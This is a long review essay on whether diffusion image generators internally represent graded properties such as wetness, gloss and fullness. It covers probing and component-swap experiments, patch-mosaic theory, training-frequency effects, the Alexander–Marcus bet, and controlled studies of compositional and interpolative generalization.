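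At step 6 of 28, the system correctly answered 67% of questions about details the prompt hadn't specified. It got 36% right without any activations, and a vision-language model shown the blurry picture decoded at the same step got 44%. To check whether the denoiser uses this kind of information, the researchers had the system identify the parts that produce an attribute, then tested those parts.

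The researchers generated two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one attribute, such as whether the subject was wet or dry. They estimated how much each of 1,375 components, mostly individual attention heads, contributed to the difference between the system's two outputs. To test the estimates, they regenerated one picture while replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other picture.

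Swapping the outputs of eight components between the two pictures in a pair changed wet to dry or dry to wet in 10 of 16 pairs, compared with 1 of 16 for random components. For red and blue doors, the swap changed the color in 11 pairs, compared with none for random components. Nothing in the image generator was trained for this test, so the components already carried the difference. The test pairs also differed from the pairs used to find the components, which suggests that the same components handle wetness for various subjects. However, the swapped outputs may also have carried other differences between the two pictures, and some of the highest-scoring components mattered for every attribute.

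In a further experiment, the researchers trained a LoRA on only eight components at a time. As well as random components, they tried the eight that mattered most for a different attribute, the main subject of the picture. The table shows the share of 200 pictures in which a judge model saw the intended change:

| Intended change | Random components (%) | Components for main subject (%) | Components for this attribute (%) |
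|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 9.5 | 24.5 | 33 |
| Dry to wet | 4 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Vivid colours to grayscale | 0 | 9 | 33 |
| Photograph to oil painting | 19 | 27.5 | 59.5 |

The chosen components did best every time, but the middle column makes the results for doors and wetness less striking, because part of the advantage over random components comes from choosing components that matter for pictures in general. The remaining gaps, 8.5 points for doors and 5.5 for wetness, are each about 1.9 standard errors even if we treat all 200 pictures as independent. They aren't quite independent, because each prompt produced two of them.

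Swapping eight components changed wetness in 10 of 16 pairs, while training eight components made only 12% of pictures wet. The swap supplied outputs from a picture that was already wet, in the right places and at every step, whereas the LoRA had to produce wetness with one set of adjustments for every subject. The LoRA's task is closer to controlling wetness in general, and these components did it poorly.

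Neither experiment tested intermediate levels of wetness. A simple extension would mix the components' outputs from the dry and wet pictures in different proportions and ask people how wet each result looks. If a 50% mix gave damp hair and damp pavements, the components would be representing wetness on something like a scale. If every picture stayed dry up to some point and then became soaked, the components might only be switching between two patterns.

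### Gloss in seven steps

The clearest internal scale for a material property comes from a model trained on pictures the researchers made themselves. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) trained a GAN called StyleGAN2 on 10,080 unlabelled pictures of objects. The pictures covered every combination of three styles (charcoal, ink and oil), 20 shapes, four lighting conditions, six colours and seven levels of gloss, from matte to shiny.

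Another network then converted pictures into the 16 lists of numbers that control the GAN's layers. Gloss was concentrated in the list for layer 6, style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear probe on layer 6 ranked the pictures by gloss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the numbers for the middle layers changed gloss and style but had little effect on shape and colour, so the generator used the layers that carried gloss.

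The test pictures weren't used to fit the probe, but the fitting set probably contained near copies of them, such as the same shape and gloss in another colour. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well the probe would work on a new shape. Still, a model trained only to imitate pictures developed an orderly scale for gloss across three very different ways of drawing it.

The researchers first used an existing dataset in which artists had painted a separate sphere for each gloss level, so the brushstrokes also differed between levels. In a preliminary experiment, the model began to group pictures by brushstroke instead of gloss, and the researchers had to rebuild the dataset with the same strokes at every level. A probe on the first model might have predicted gloss quite well from the strokes alone.

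Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also connected the GAN's style and gloss numbers to the diffusion model SDXL through a small trained network, and compared the result with other generators. They gave 21 people sets of five pictures to arrange from matte to glossy:

| Method | Pictures in the right position (%) | Average error (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| GAN scale connected to SDXL | 79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 66 | 0.42 |
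| Concept Sliders | 48 | 0.90 |
| Artist-Inator, a stylisation tool | 43 | 0.92 |
| Random order (calculated) | 20 | 1.60 |

All four methods did much better than chance, so each had some control over the order. We can't tell from the best result whether SDXL had a scale for gloss beforehand, because the connecting network was trained on the gloss pictures. GPT Image 1.5 is more interesting on this question because it worked from text prompts and got two thirds of the pictures in the right place. It still had trouble with a glossy pineapple, adding a pineapple-like texture to the surface as the requested gloss increased.

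## How much surface statistics can explain

The experiments on gloss, wetness and door colour found parts of a network that control a property, but a sceptic could accept those results and still doubt that the network represents the property itself. In a picture, gloss appears as small bright highlights, and wetness mostly as darker, shiny surfaces. A direction that makes objects glossier may only add highlights where similar training pictures had them. The network would then control a visual effect without representing the material that causes it.

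The strongest version of the objection is that a process simpler than representing the property internally could have produced every picture in a graded series. The network might copy stored images, assemble small patches that fit together, or use learned associations between words and visual cues, such as "heavy" and a kettlebell. Evidence against one of these processes may not rule out the others.

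### Copying stored images

If a generator copies its training images, every picture in a graded series will closely resemble one of them. If those images don't include the requested level of a property, such a generator will produce the nearest level they do include. A picture that shows the requested level but resembles no training image would be evidence against copying.

Copying is a serious possibility because the training task rewards it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. For a finite set of training pictures, the denoiser with the lowest possible error estimates the clean picture as a weighted average of the whole set:

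$$\hat{x}(z)=\sum_i W_i\,x_i,\qquad W_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert z-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert z-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}$$

where $z$ is the noisy picture, $x_i$ is a training picture, $W_i$ is its weight, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. Training pictures that are close to $z$ get large weights. Each denoising step moves $z$ towards them, which raises their weights further, until one training picture has nearly all the weight and the model reproduces it. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could therefore never draw anything new.

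Real models draw new pictures, so they must fall short of this ideal. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that a small change to the network can determine whether it copies its training pictures. They trained several versions of one denoiser, each with a different number of pooling layers, on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. These layers shrink the picture inside the network, so adding more lets each output pixel depend on a larger area. With four pooling layers, the model mostly copied its training photographs. With three it drew new and fairly realistic faces, and with two the faces were badly distorted.

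There is also good evidence that larger models don't rely mainly on copying. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on non-overlapping parts of a dataset generated nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. If the models were mainly copying, their pictures should not match so closely. However, in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) found cases in which generators reproduced very specific visual templates from training. When the training set is public, a researcher running a graded test should search it for near-duplicates of the successful pictures.

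### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli then asked what a model does when it can't reach the ideal. They studied convolutional networks without attention, which have two built-in limits. The first is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels. The second is translation symmetry, meaning the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

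They calculated the best possible denoiser under these limits. It is still a weighted average, but each pixel now has its own:

$$\hat{x}_p(z)=\sum_{q} W_q(z_{\Omega_p})\,q_0$$

where $p$ is a pixel, $z_{\Omega_p}$ is the noisy patch around it, $q$ is any patch of the same size from anywhere in any training picture, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of that patch. The weight $W_q$ has the same form as before but compares only the two patches. Different parts of the new picture can therefore settle on patches from different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

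Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only those two pictures, while the local one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, and almost all of them are new.

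Novelty alone is weak evidence of representation, because the local denoiser does not represent shapes or objects, yet it produces a huge number of pictures that were not in its training data. Levine and Weiss's faces support the same conclusion, since removing a pooling layer would not plausibly give a network a concept of faces.

The patch account also weakens the held-out level test. A patch containing the water's edge looks much the same at every height in a straight-sided glass, so a model that combines patches from its training images could place the edge halfway up even if it had only seen glasses that were 25 and 75 percent full. It would then produce a new image, a half-full glass, without representing fullness as a scale. However, Kamb and Ganguli's model takes no prompt, so it could not place the edge halfway up on request. The informative result is therefore a series in which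 the water reaches the requested height each time, including heights absent from training.

### How well the patch theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula against trained networks on four sets of tiny pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, faces and small photographs of objects. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The median $r^2$, the share of variation in pixel values that the prediction explained, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the network. They had to fit the window's size at each step to the trained network. The window started large and shrank to less than about five pixels near the end.

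The small late window explains why some trained networks made the familiar mistake of drawing trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Once the window is small, two distant regions can each start to become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are. The formula often made the same mistake from the same noise.

The match was weaker for a network with self-attention, which can combine information from the whole picture. On 100 pictures, the median $r^2$ was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. In the most common kind of result, the network seemed to start from the same mosaic but turn part of it into a recognisable object and smooth the background.

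With an $r^2$ of 0.77, patches still predict much of the picture, but the remainder could include the property we care about. Raising the water in a glass by a tenth of its height changes only a thin band of pixels, so a prediction could explain nearly all the variation in a picture and still get the water level wrong. The theory has also been tested only on small pictures without prompts, and those tests don't show how much of Stable Diffusion's response to "half full" comes from patches.

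Patches are enough for some image generation tasks. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that generates variations on a single picture from its patches, without training. The quality is similar to or better than that of earlier diffusion models trained for the same task. But when Levine and Weiss tried a simple denoiser that worked on patches of faces, it failed to produce good new faces. They also reduced the number of channels in their standard network without changing the size of its window, and the faces became blurred. Locality is therefore only part of the explanation, even for small networks.

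Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, study when patches stop being enough. They divide a noisy picture into a patch $A$, its surroundings $B$ and the rest of the picture $C$, and use the quantity

$$I(A;C\mid B)=I(A;BC)-I(A;B)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the result is zero, the rest of the picture adds nothing to what the surroundings already reveal about the patch. If it is large, a denoiser that sees only the surroundings will make mistakes.

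Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the period when distant context matters falls within the period when the picture commits to a class, such as cat or dog. They cite another recent study in which the two periods coincided in Stable Diffusion 3 and a second diffusion model. They attribute this to the class being a common cause of distant details. For example, stripes in one corner of a picture make stripes elsewhere more likely because both depend on the animal being a zebra. In Stable Diffusion 3, blocking the exchange of information between distant regions changed the model's predictions less when the model had a description of the picture than when it didn't.

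A water level could also be a common cause, since it sets the height of the water at both ends of a long aquarium. If a pillar hid the middle of the aquarium, a model that used only small patches would often draw the water at different heights on either side. Consistent heights would be evidence against the small-patch account, but weaker evidence against Kamb and Ganguli's version, which uses large windows in the early steps, when the network could set a rough water level for the whole tank.

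Liu and colleagues note that the total number of objects is different, because knowing it makes distant regions of a picture more dependent on one another. If a picture has five apples and three are on the left, the other two must be on the right. This may be one reason why generators are bad at counting.

### Shadows and vanishing points

If generators mostly coordinate nearby regions, their pictures should contain errors in relations that span the whole scene. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) looked for such errors in shadows and perspective. In a correct picture, parallel lines in the scene converge on the same vanishing point, and shadows are consistent with the position of the light.

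In one study, researchers trained three classifiers to distinguish real photographs from generated pictures. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third a map of the camera's perspective. None received the pixels. To keep odd textures from revealing which pictures were generated, the researchers first selected pictures that a pixel-based classifier couldn't identify as real or generated. On a set of difficult indoor scenes, the pixel classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.51, about chance, while the line classifier's was 0.82. Across all the tests, the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97.

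The classifiers learned from pictures by one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and SDXL, though not on those from DeepFloyd. Kramer and colleagues' raters had given DALL-E 2's shadows almost the same scores as real ones, and the classifier results suggest that people can overlook errors in shadows.

A classifier's score doesn't show how large or how common the errors are, because generated scenes might also differ from real ones in simpler ways, such as containing more straight lines. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind did better than chance but worse than the full classifiers. They also examined which regions influenced the classifiers, and found shadows pointing in inconsistent directions and distorted walls and ceilings.

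The results fit the patch account well, but they don't show that the networks lack a representation of space. Ding could read the camera's direction from PixArt-α's activations, although editing that pattern barely moved the view. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that generators may "understand" geometry without fully translating it into the picture. A rough representation of depth would be enough to make distant chairs smaller, but not to make every line in a room meet at one point. Sarkar and colleagues speculate that more data alone won't solve the problem and that generators need a different structure. They tested generators from 2023, so their results can't show whether newer ones have solved it.

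### Cues, words and frequency

A generator that relies on links between words and visual cues should do best on combinations that are common in its training captions. Given a series of prompts for increasing fill levels, it would draw the right levels in familiar containers but drift towards the usual level in others, as older generators did with wine glasses. It might also show a property by drawing something that often accompanies it, like the fallen blocks that may have made DALL-E 2's towers look unstable. If the generator were equally accurate on common and rare combinations, that would be evidence against this explanation, provided that it could draw each object and had learned each word.

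Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, measured how the frequency of relations such as "dog chasing a ball" affects how well a model depicts them. They searched about 1.3 billion training captions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 for combinations of subject, verb and object, and generated one picture for each of about 769 combinations. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

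Among relations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, ratings rose by 0.31 with each tenfold increase in frequency. When a relation appeared more than 100 times, 18 of 26 pictures succeeded. For prompts containing the more common of two opposite relations, ratings rose with that relation's frequency and fell with the frequency of its reverse.

The reversed relation did not always have a clear effect. When the requested relation had never appeared in training, most pictures failed, but how often its reverse had appeared made no significant difference (−0.06, p = 0.38). The usual roles of the words mattered more. "Ball chasing a dog" seems to fail partly because balls are usually chased, whether by a dog or by something else.

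Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the model mixes and matches what it has seen rather than using an abstract rule for combining words. The frequency effect is strong evidence that specific pairings matter. But in this group of prompts the correlation between frequency and rating was only 0.42, or about 18% of the variation, and some relations with ten or fewer examples succeeded. A network with a general representation might also need many examples to learn which words should activate it. The same method would work well for fullness, since a researcher could count how often "full" and "half full" occur with each container in a public set of captions, then check whether the slopes in the graded test vary with those counts.

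### Defaults and missing objects

Generators also strongly favor certain defaults when a prompt leaves a detail open. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on about 100 everyday objects. For each object, the study used three prompts with common settings, such as a cookie in a bakery, and three with unusual ones, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, and generated 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about the pictures, such as what shape the cookie was. Its answers matched the majority of human raters about 90% of the time.

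The researchers measured variety with normalised entropy:

$$\hat{H}=-\frac{\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pictures with the answer $v$, and $n$ is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The most varied model averaged only 0.64. FLUX.1-dev drew round cookies 98.3% of the time. Rassin and colleagues trace such habits partly to captions that say "cookie" without mentioning the shape.

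A model can have a default like this and still represent shape well. The same model drew varied cookies when the prompt asked for them, so it used the usual shape only when the prompt didn't specify another. The older wine glasses are stronger evidence against a good representation, because the prompt specified how full the glass should be and the picture didn't match. Even then, the network may represent fullness in a way that the prompt's wording doesn't activate, much as Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw empty objects but often didn't when asked.

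This reply could explain away any failure, so it needs support from probes and interventions. If these tests reveal no usable pattern for the level across many layers and objects, assuming that one exists becomes hard to justify.

Bohacek and colleagues looked for image generators' tendencies more systematically. They took real pictures with captions and generated new pictures from the same captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to DINOv2's activations for both sets, which sorted the pictures' content into 32,000 visual concepts. They scored each concept from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant it was equally prevalent in both sets, and called concepts below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated.

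The generators underproduced bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and overproduced palm trees and wooden backgrounds. These differences show that the generators don't simply reproduce the frequencies of real pictures, but they are weak evidence about what the generators represent internally. A caption may not have mentioned the bird feeder in the original photograph, in which case the prompt didn't include one. The sparse autoencoder was also applied to the finished pictures through another network, so a concept the generator underproduced could still be present in its own activations.

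### The bet between Scott Alexander and a commenter

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had a similar public argument about compositionality, the ability to combine parts into the whole that a description specifies.

Marcus, in *Form, function, and the giant gulf* (2022), separated three questions: whether generators draw high-quality pictures, whether the pictures match the words, and whether the systems understand the world they depict. He answered yes to the first and found mixed results on the second. For the third, he proposed tasks that depend on what parts are for, such as drawing a bicycle and labelling the parts that roll on the ground, and Stable Diffusion did badly on them. He argued that a system can draw an excellent bicycle without knowing what wheels do.

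Alexander expected better language models and larger systems to fix the failures people were pointing out. In June 2022 a commenter called Vitor replied that the task required "an actual internal world model", and the two bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the terms. Alexander and Vitor chose five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and a stained-glass picture of a woman with a key-holding raven on her shoulder. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a generator got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for each of three prompts.

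| Date | Generator | Prompts passed (of 5) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Edwin Chen's team at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge, Gwern, confirming the win |

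Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). Imagen didn't generate people at the time, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Chen's team rejected two of the three passes he counted, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the farmer scene was wrong in several ways. The score on the five prompts was therefore three or one, depending on how strict the judge was.

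Allowing ten pictures per prompt was also generous. A generator that drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once on each prompt, and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. But Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try, which is much better than the bet required.

### What each side concluded

Alexander thought the result supported his view that understanding is a matter of degree. He argued that a system starts by matching shallow patterns and moves on to deeper ones, and that people say it really understands when its patterns are as deep as their own. He also reported that GPT-4o couldn't correctly draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper bearing a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He suggested that the system had trouble keeping track of so many details, much as a person would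 after hearing the request once.

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have trained on similar examples. He added that many mechanisms can produce the same correct picture. GPT-4o also failed four times on a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. Marcus offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

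Marcus's point about mechanisms is correct, and it applies to every graded series judged only by its pictures. Contamination is less convincing as an explanation of the whole improvement. He reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The stage prompt is also a poor comparison because, like GenEval 2's longest prompts, it contains many more details to get wrong. A system that got each of ten details right 85% of the time would have a 42% chance of failing four times in a row.

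Passing the bet's prompts shows that the system could keep track of which attribute belonged to which object in some unusual scenes. DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, as a simple link between lipstick and human faces would predict, but GPT-4o did not make this mistake. Passing does not establish how often the system would succeed on other prompts. Even if the five had been a random sample, a system with a true success rate of 55% would pass all five about 5% of the time. The prompts also ask for categories, such as a red ball or a top hat, so passing them does not show whether the system has a scale for fullness or weight.

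Alexander's and Marcus's predictions conflicted less than the titles of their posts suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* (2022), Alexander declined to bet on whether Marcus would find new failures in GPT-4, because he agreed that Marcus would. Alexander expected particular failures to disappear and Marcus expected others to remain, and both have happened. They still disagree about whether deeper pattern-matching ever amounts to understanding, which no list of prompts can settle.

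Results on object parts have changed quickly as well. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) reported that ChatGPT got 13 of 17 requests for unusual parts wrong after three tries each, and suggested that progress might require new approaches. GPT-4o did much better when Davis repeated the requests in July 2025, but its remaining mistakes often concerned how objects work. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* describes a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible. One result would have been impossible to pedal, and after Davis's corrections only one pedal was visible.

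Errors of this kind continued in 2026. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider without its left front leg, and the system removed a different leg. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reports that systems still label pictures badly. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (2026), found that a labelled bicycle was better than earlier ones but still had several parts misnamed. A tandem had more serious errors, including a derailleur stuck inside the back wheel. He acknowledges that the average person couldn't complete the tandem task either. Most people who failed it would still know which parts of a tandem roll on the ground, so a system's failure at the task doesn't show that it lacks this simpler knowledge.

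## Whether a property learned on some examples extends to new ones

Alexander and Marcus were arguing about systems whose training data neither of them could inspect, so they couldn't tell how much a correct picture differed from the training examples. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on pictures they made themselves. They can leave out, say, every glass between 40 and 60 percent full. If the model then draws a half-full glass on request, it can't have copied the level from an example.

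The prompt can ask for something new in three ways:

- **Combination:** the model has seen wine glasses, and other containers that are 75 percent full, but no wine glass that is 75 percent full.
- **Interpolation:** the model has seen containers at 25 and 75 percent, but at no level in between.
- **Extrapolation:** the model has seen nothing above 75 percent, and the prompt asks for a full container.

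The same request can require different kinds of generalization from different models. A wine glass filled to the brim is a new combination of a familiar container and a familiar level of fullness if the model uses one scale of fullness for all containers, but it is beyond the range of the training examples if the model has a separate scale for wine glasses.

### New combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures that each showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The prompt was a list of three numbers, one each for shape, color and size, so no text encoder could distort the request.

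The main experiment trained the model on only four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. (One list in the paper gives a slightly different set, but it doesn't fit the reported results.) Three of the withheld combinations, such as a large blue triangle, differed from a training example in only one property, while the fourth, a small blue triangle, differed from every training example in at least two.

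The researchers scored the pictures with a classifier for each property and multiplied the three probabilities. By the fourth pass through the training set, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it drew nearly everything in red, the most common training colour, until about the tenth pass. It learned to use blue in combinations one change away from a training combination around the 20th pass, and in the small blue triangle around the 40th. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned nearer combinations first.

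The ability to draw the small blue triangle appeared suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this by the fact that every part has to be right at once:

$$P(\text{small blue triangle}) = p_{\text{size}}\times p_{\text{colour}}\times p_{\text{shape}}$$

If each probability is 0.5, the product is only 0.125, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.73. The researchers also give a simple model of the timing. If a network has probability $p$ of acquiring each ability at every training step, and never loses it, the probability that it has all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is

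$$P(n,t)=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p=0.05$, one ability takes 45 steps to reach a probability of 90%, a combination of three takes 66, and a combination of ten takes 89. Combinations of more abilities therefore come later, but the number of steps grows more slowly than the number of abilities.

The experiment is weaker evidence for multiplication than one would expect from the formula. The model learned colour long after shape and size, so by the time the score jumped, changes in the product came mostly from colour, and a single slowly learned property would have produced much the same curve.

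The product rule still applies to graded prompts. As with GenEval 2's long prompts, each extra detail is another thing the generator can get wrong, so a researcher should score the level separately, using only pictures in which the container is right.

In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues arranged the training set so that every small shape was a triangle. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct this, and further training on small circles made the model lose other things it had learned. Older generators may have come to associate wine glasses with being half full in the same way.

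The model didn't always need many counterexamples, however. In a test that varied the number of large blue circles in the training set, it started learning to change colour with about ten, but needed more to learn to change shape.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

In a follow-up, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns a withheld combination. They trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each. At intervals during training, they asked for a small blue circle and plotted the colour and size of the result in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each property. In this graph, the four kinds of circle form the corners of a square.

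The model didn't head straight for the right corner. If the training pictures differed more in size than in colour, it first drew small red circles, and if they differed more in colour, it first drew large blue ones. Then its path turned sharply towards small blue circles. Park and colleagues measure the strength of a property in the training pictures by its concept signal,

$$\sigma_i=\left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

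where $z$ is the list of properties, $z_i$ is one of them, and $G$ is the process that turns the list into a picture. The signal is large if a small change in the property changes the picture a lot. Models learned properties with a stronger signal in fewer steps. By this reasoning, red wine should teach a model about fullness faster than water does, because raising the level of red wine changes the picture more.

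The researchers then tested whether the model could draw a small blue circle before it did so on request. They trained it five times and tried three methods at different points in training:

| Method | When the model drew small blue circles reliably |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | After about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Adding the component for "blue" inside the network | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
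| Exaggerating the colour in the prompt | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

The researchers exaggerated the colour by changing its red, green and blue values from, for example, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Neither method worked well until about 6,000 steps, when the path also turned. So these methods didn't simply force the colour onto a model that couldn't combine it with size.

Another test helps explain the delay. Park and colleagues took the prompt-processing part of the finished network and inserted it into earlier versions of the same network. If the finished network followed ordinary prompts, the combined network began to follow them at about the point in training where the special methods had begun to work. The rest of the network could therefore draw small blue circles before the prompt-processing part had learned to give it the right input for them.

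They found an even longer delay with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After two million training steps without pictures of women in hats, the model still didn't draw a woman in a hat from an ordinary prompt. Intervening on its activations could make it draw one from about 500,000 steps onward.

Incomplete captions can cause the same problem. Park and colleagues deleted the word "red" from a growing share of the prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. As the share rose, the triangle it drew went from blue to purple to red. With half of the colour words missing, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked after about 1,000. Web captions that don't mention how full the glass is could similarly lead a generator to treat half full as part of what "wine glass" means.

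A failed graded prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model can't draw that level of the property. Before concluding that it can't, a researcher should try exaggerating the request and steering the activations. The forum user who got a full wine glass did the first of these informally, by grossly exaggerating the prompt.

But these experiments tested only whether a circle was blue, and a graded test must also check intermediate values. An exaggerated prompt might get the model to draw a wine glass full to the brim even if it still couldn't draw one three-quarters full. To find a hidden scale of fullness, a researcher would have to exaggerate by different amounts and check that the fill level rises correspondingly.

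### Values inside a gap

A model's pictures naturally vary a little around its training examples. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, describe an early demonstration by Zhao and colleagues (2018), in which models trained on pictures of coloured dots sometimes drew a few more or fewer dots than any training picture contained. A model trained on glasses 45 and 55 percent full might similarly produce one 50 percent full by accident, so a test of interpolation needs a wide gap between the training values.

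Liang, Liu and colleagues made such a gap in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024), whose experiment is probably the closest controlled equivalent of a graded-prompt test. Each 32-by-32-pixel picture showed a vertical stripe crossing a horizontal one. The prompt gave the vertical stripe's position as a number $x$ and the horizontal stripe's as a number $y$. With positions spaced 0.1 pixels apart, a full set contained 102,400 pictures.

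The researchers removed every picture in which $x$ or $y$ was between 13 and 19. For fullness, this would be like removing every glass between about 41 and 59 percent full. They then asked for stripes in the gap and counted a position as correct if it was within one pixel.

When only $x$ was in the gap, the model was usually right about the horizontal stripe and wrong about the vertical one. When only $y$ was in the gap, the reverse happened, and when both were, it usually got both wrong. So it could control one stripe independently of the other, but couldn't reliably work out a missing position from those on either side. Accuracy in the gap fell gradually as the gap widened.

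The model did much better when Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes at every position, including those in the gap, but still no crossed stripes there. It then placed both stripes accurately throughout the gap. When trained on single stripes alone, the model tended to draw only one of the two stripes, but adding a few pictures in which stripes partly crossed at the edge solved this.

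This kind of learning also needs less data. In a version of the task with a small blob instead of crossed stripes, the number of training pictures a model needed to reach 60% accuracy grew in proportion to the picture's width when the training set included single stripes, and with the square of the width when it didn't. If the same held for containers, a model could learn 100 objects and 20 levels from examples of each object and each level, plus some combinations, without seeing all 2,000 pairings.

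*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (2024), a preliminary version of this work, left blobs out of a patch in the middle of the picture, removing about 3.5% or 10% of the training set. The models filled both holes fairly well. But every $x$ and every $y$ in each hole also occurred outside it, so the models only had to combine familiar values, not interpolate new ones.

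### Why the gap is difficult

Liang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the network's activations. They trained a model on pictures of blobs, with the opposite edges of each picture treated as joined. Then, at different horizontal positions, they measured the directions in which the activations changed as a blob moved vertically. The directions for different horizontal positions were nearly at right angles to one another, whereas a single scale for vertical position would use the same directions each time.

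The researchers conclude that the network treats positions more like overlapping categories than like points on a continuous line, which would explain its trouble with unseen values. If the measurement is taken at face value, the network also used no single pattern for vertical position across the picture. A network could then combine properties correctly in its pictures without a reusable internal representation of each one.

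Deschenaux and colleagues got better results by sampling differently. Their training pictures showed one white circle on a black background, always in the left or right fifth of its horizontal range. They guided the model with a classifier that told left from right, but pushed it towards both answers at once. Over ten runs, an average of 78% of the generated pictures had a circle in the middle three-fifths, where no training picture had one.

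The researchers tried the same method on CelebA faces after removing faces with mild smiles from the training set. Ordinary sampling produced mostly faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling, while the new method produced many in between. The filter may have missed some mild smiles, but this can't explain the result for circles, since they generated every circle themselves.

These results contradict Liang and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. Liang and colleagues asked for an exact position, whereas Deschenaux and colleagues counted a circle anywhere in the middle three-fifths of the range as a success. A generator that placed circles at random across the whole range would score 60%. The 78% success rate shows that the model can draw circles in the gap, but not that it can place one at a requested position. Deschenaux and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't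 yet reliably target a narrow range of values, and that the models had difficulty with intermediate rotations of three-dimensional objects.

The patch theory could also explain the circles, because a circle looks the same in the middle as it does at the side. Mild smiles are harder for it to explain, because they require coordinated changes to the mouth, cheeks and eyes. The faces are therefore better evidence that a model can produce intermediate values of a property, though they only loosely test its control of that property.

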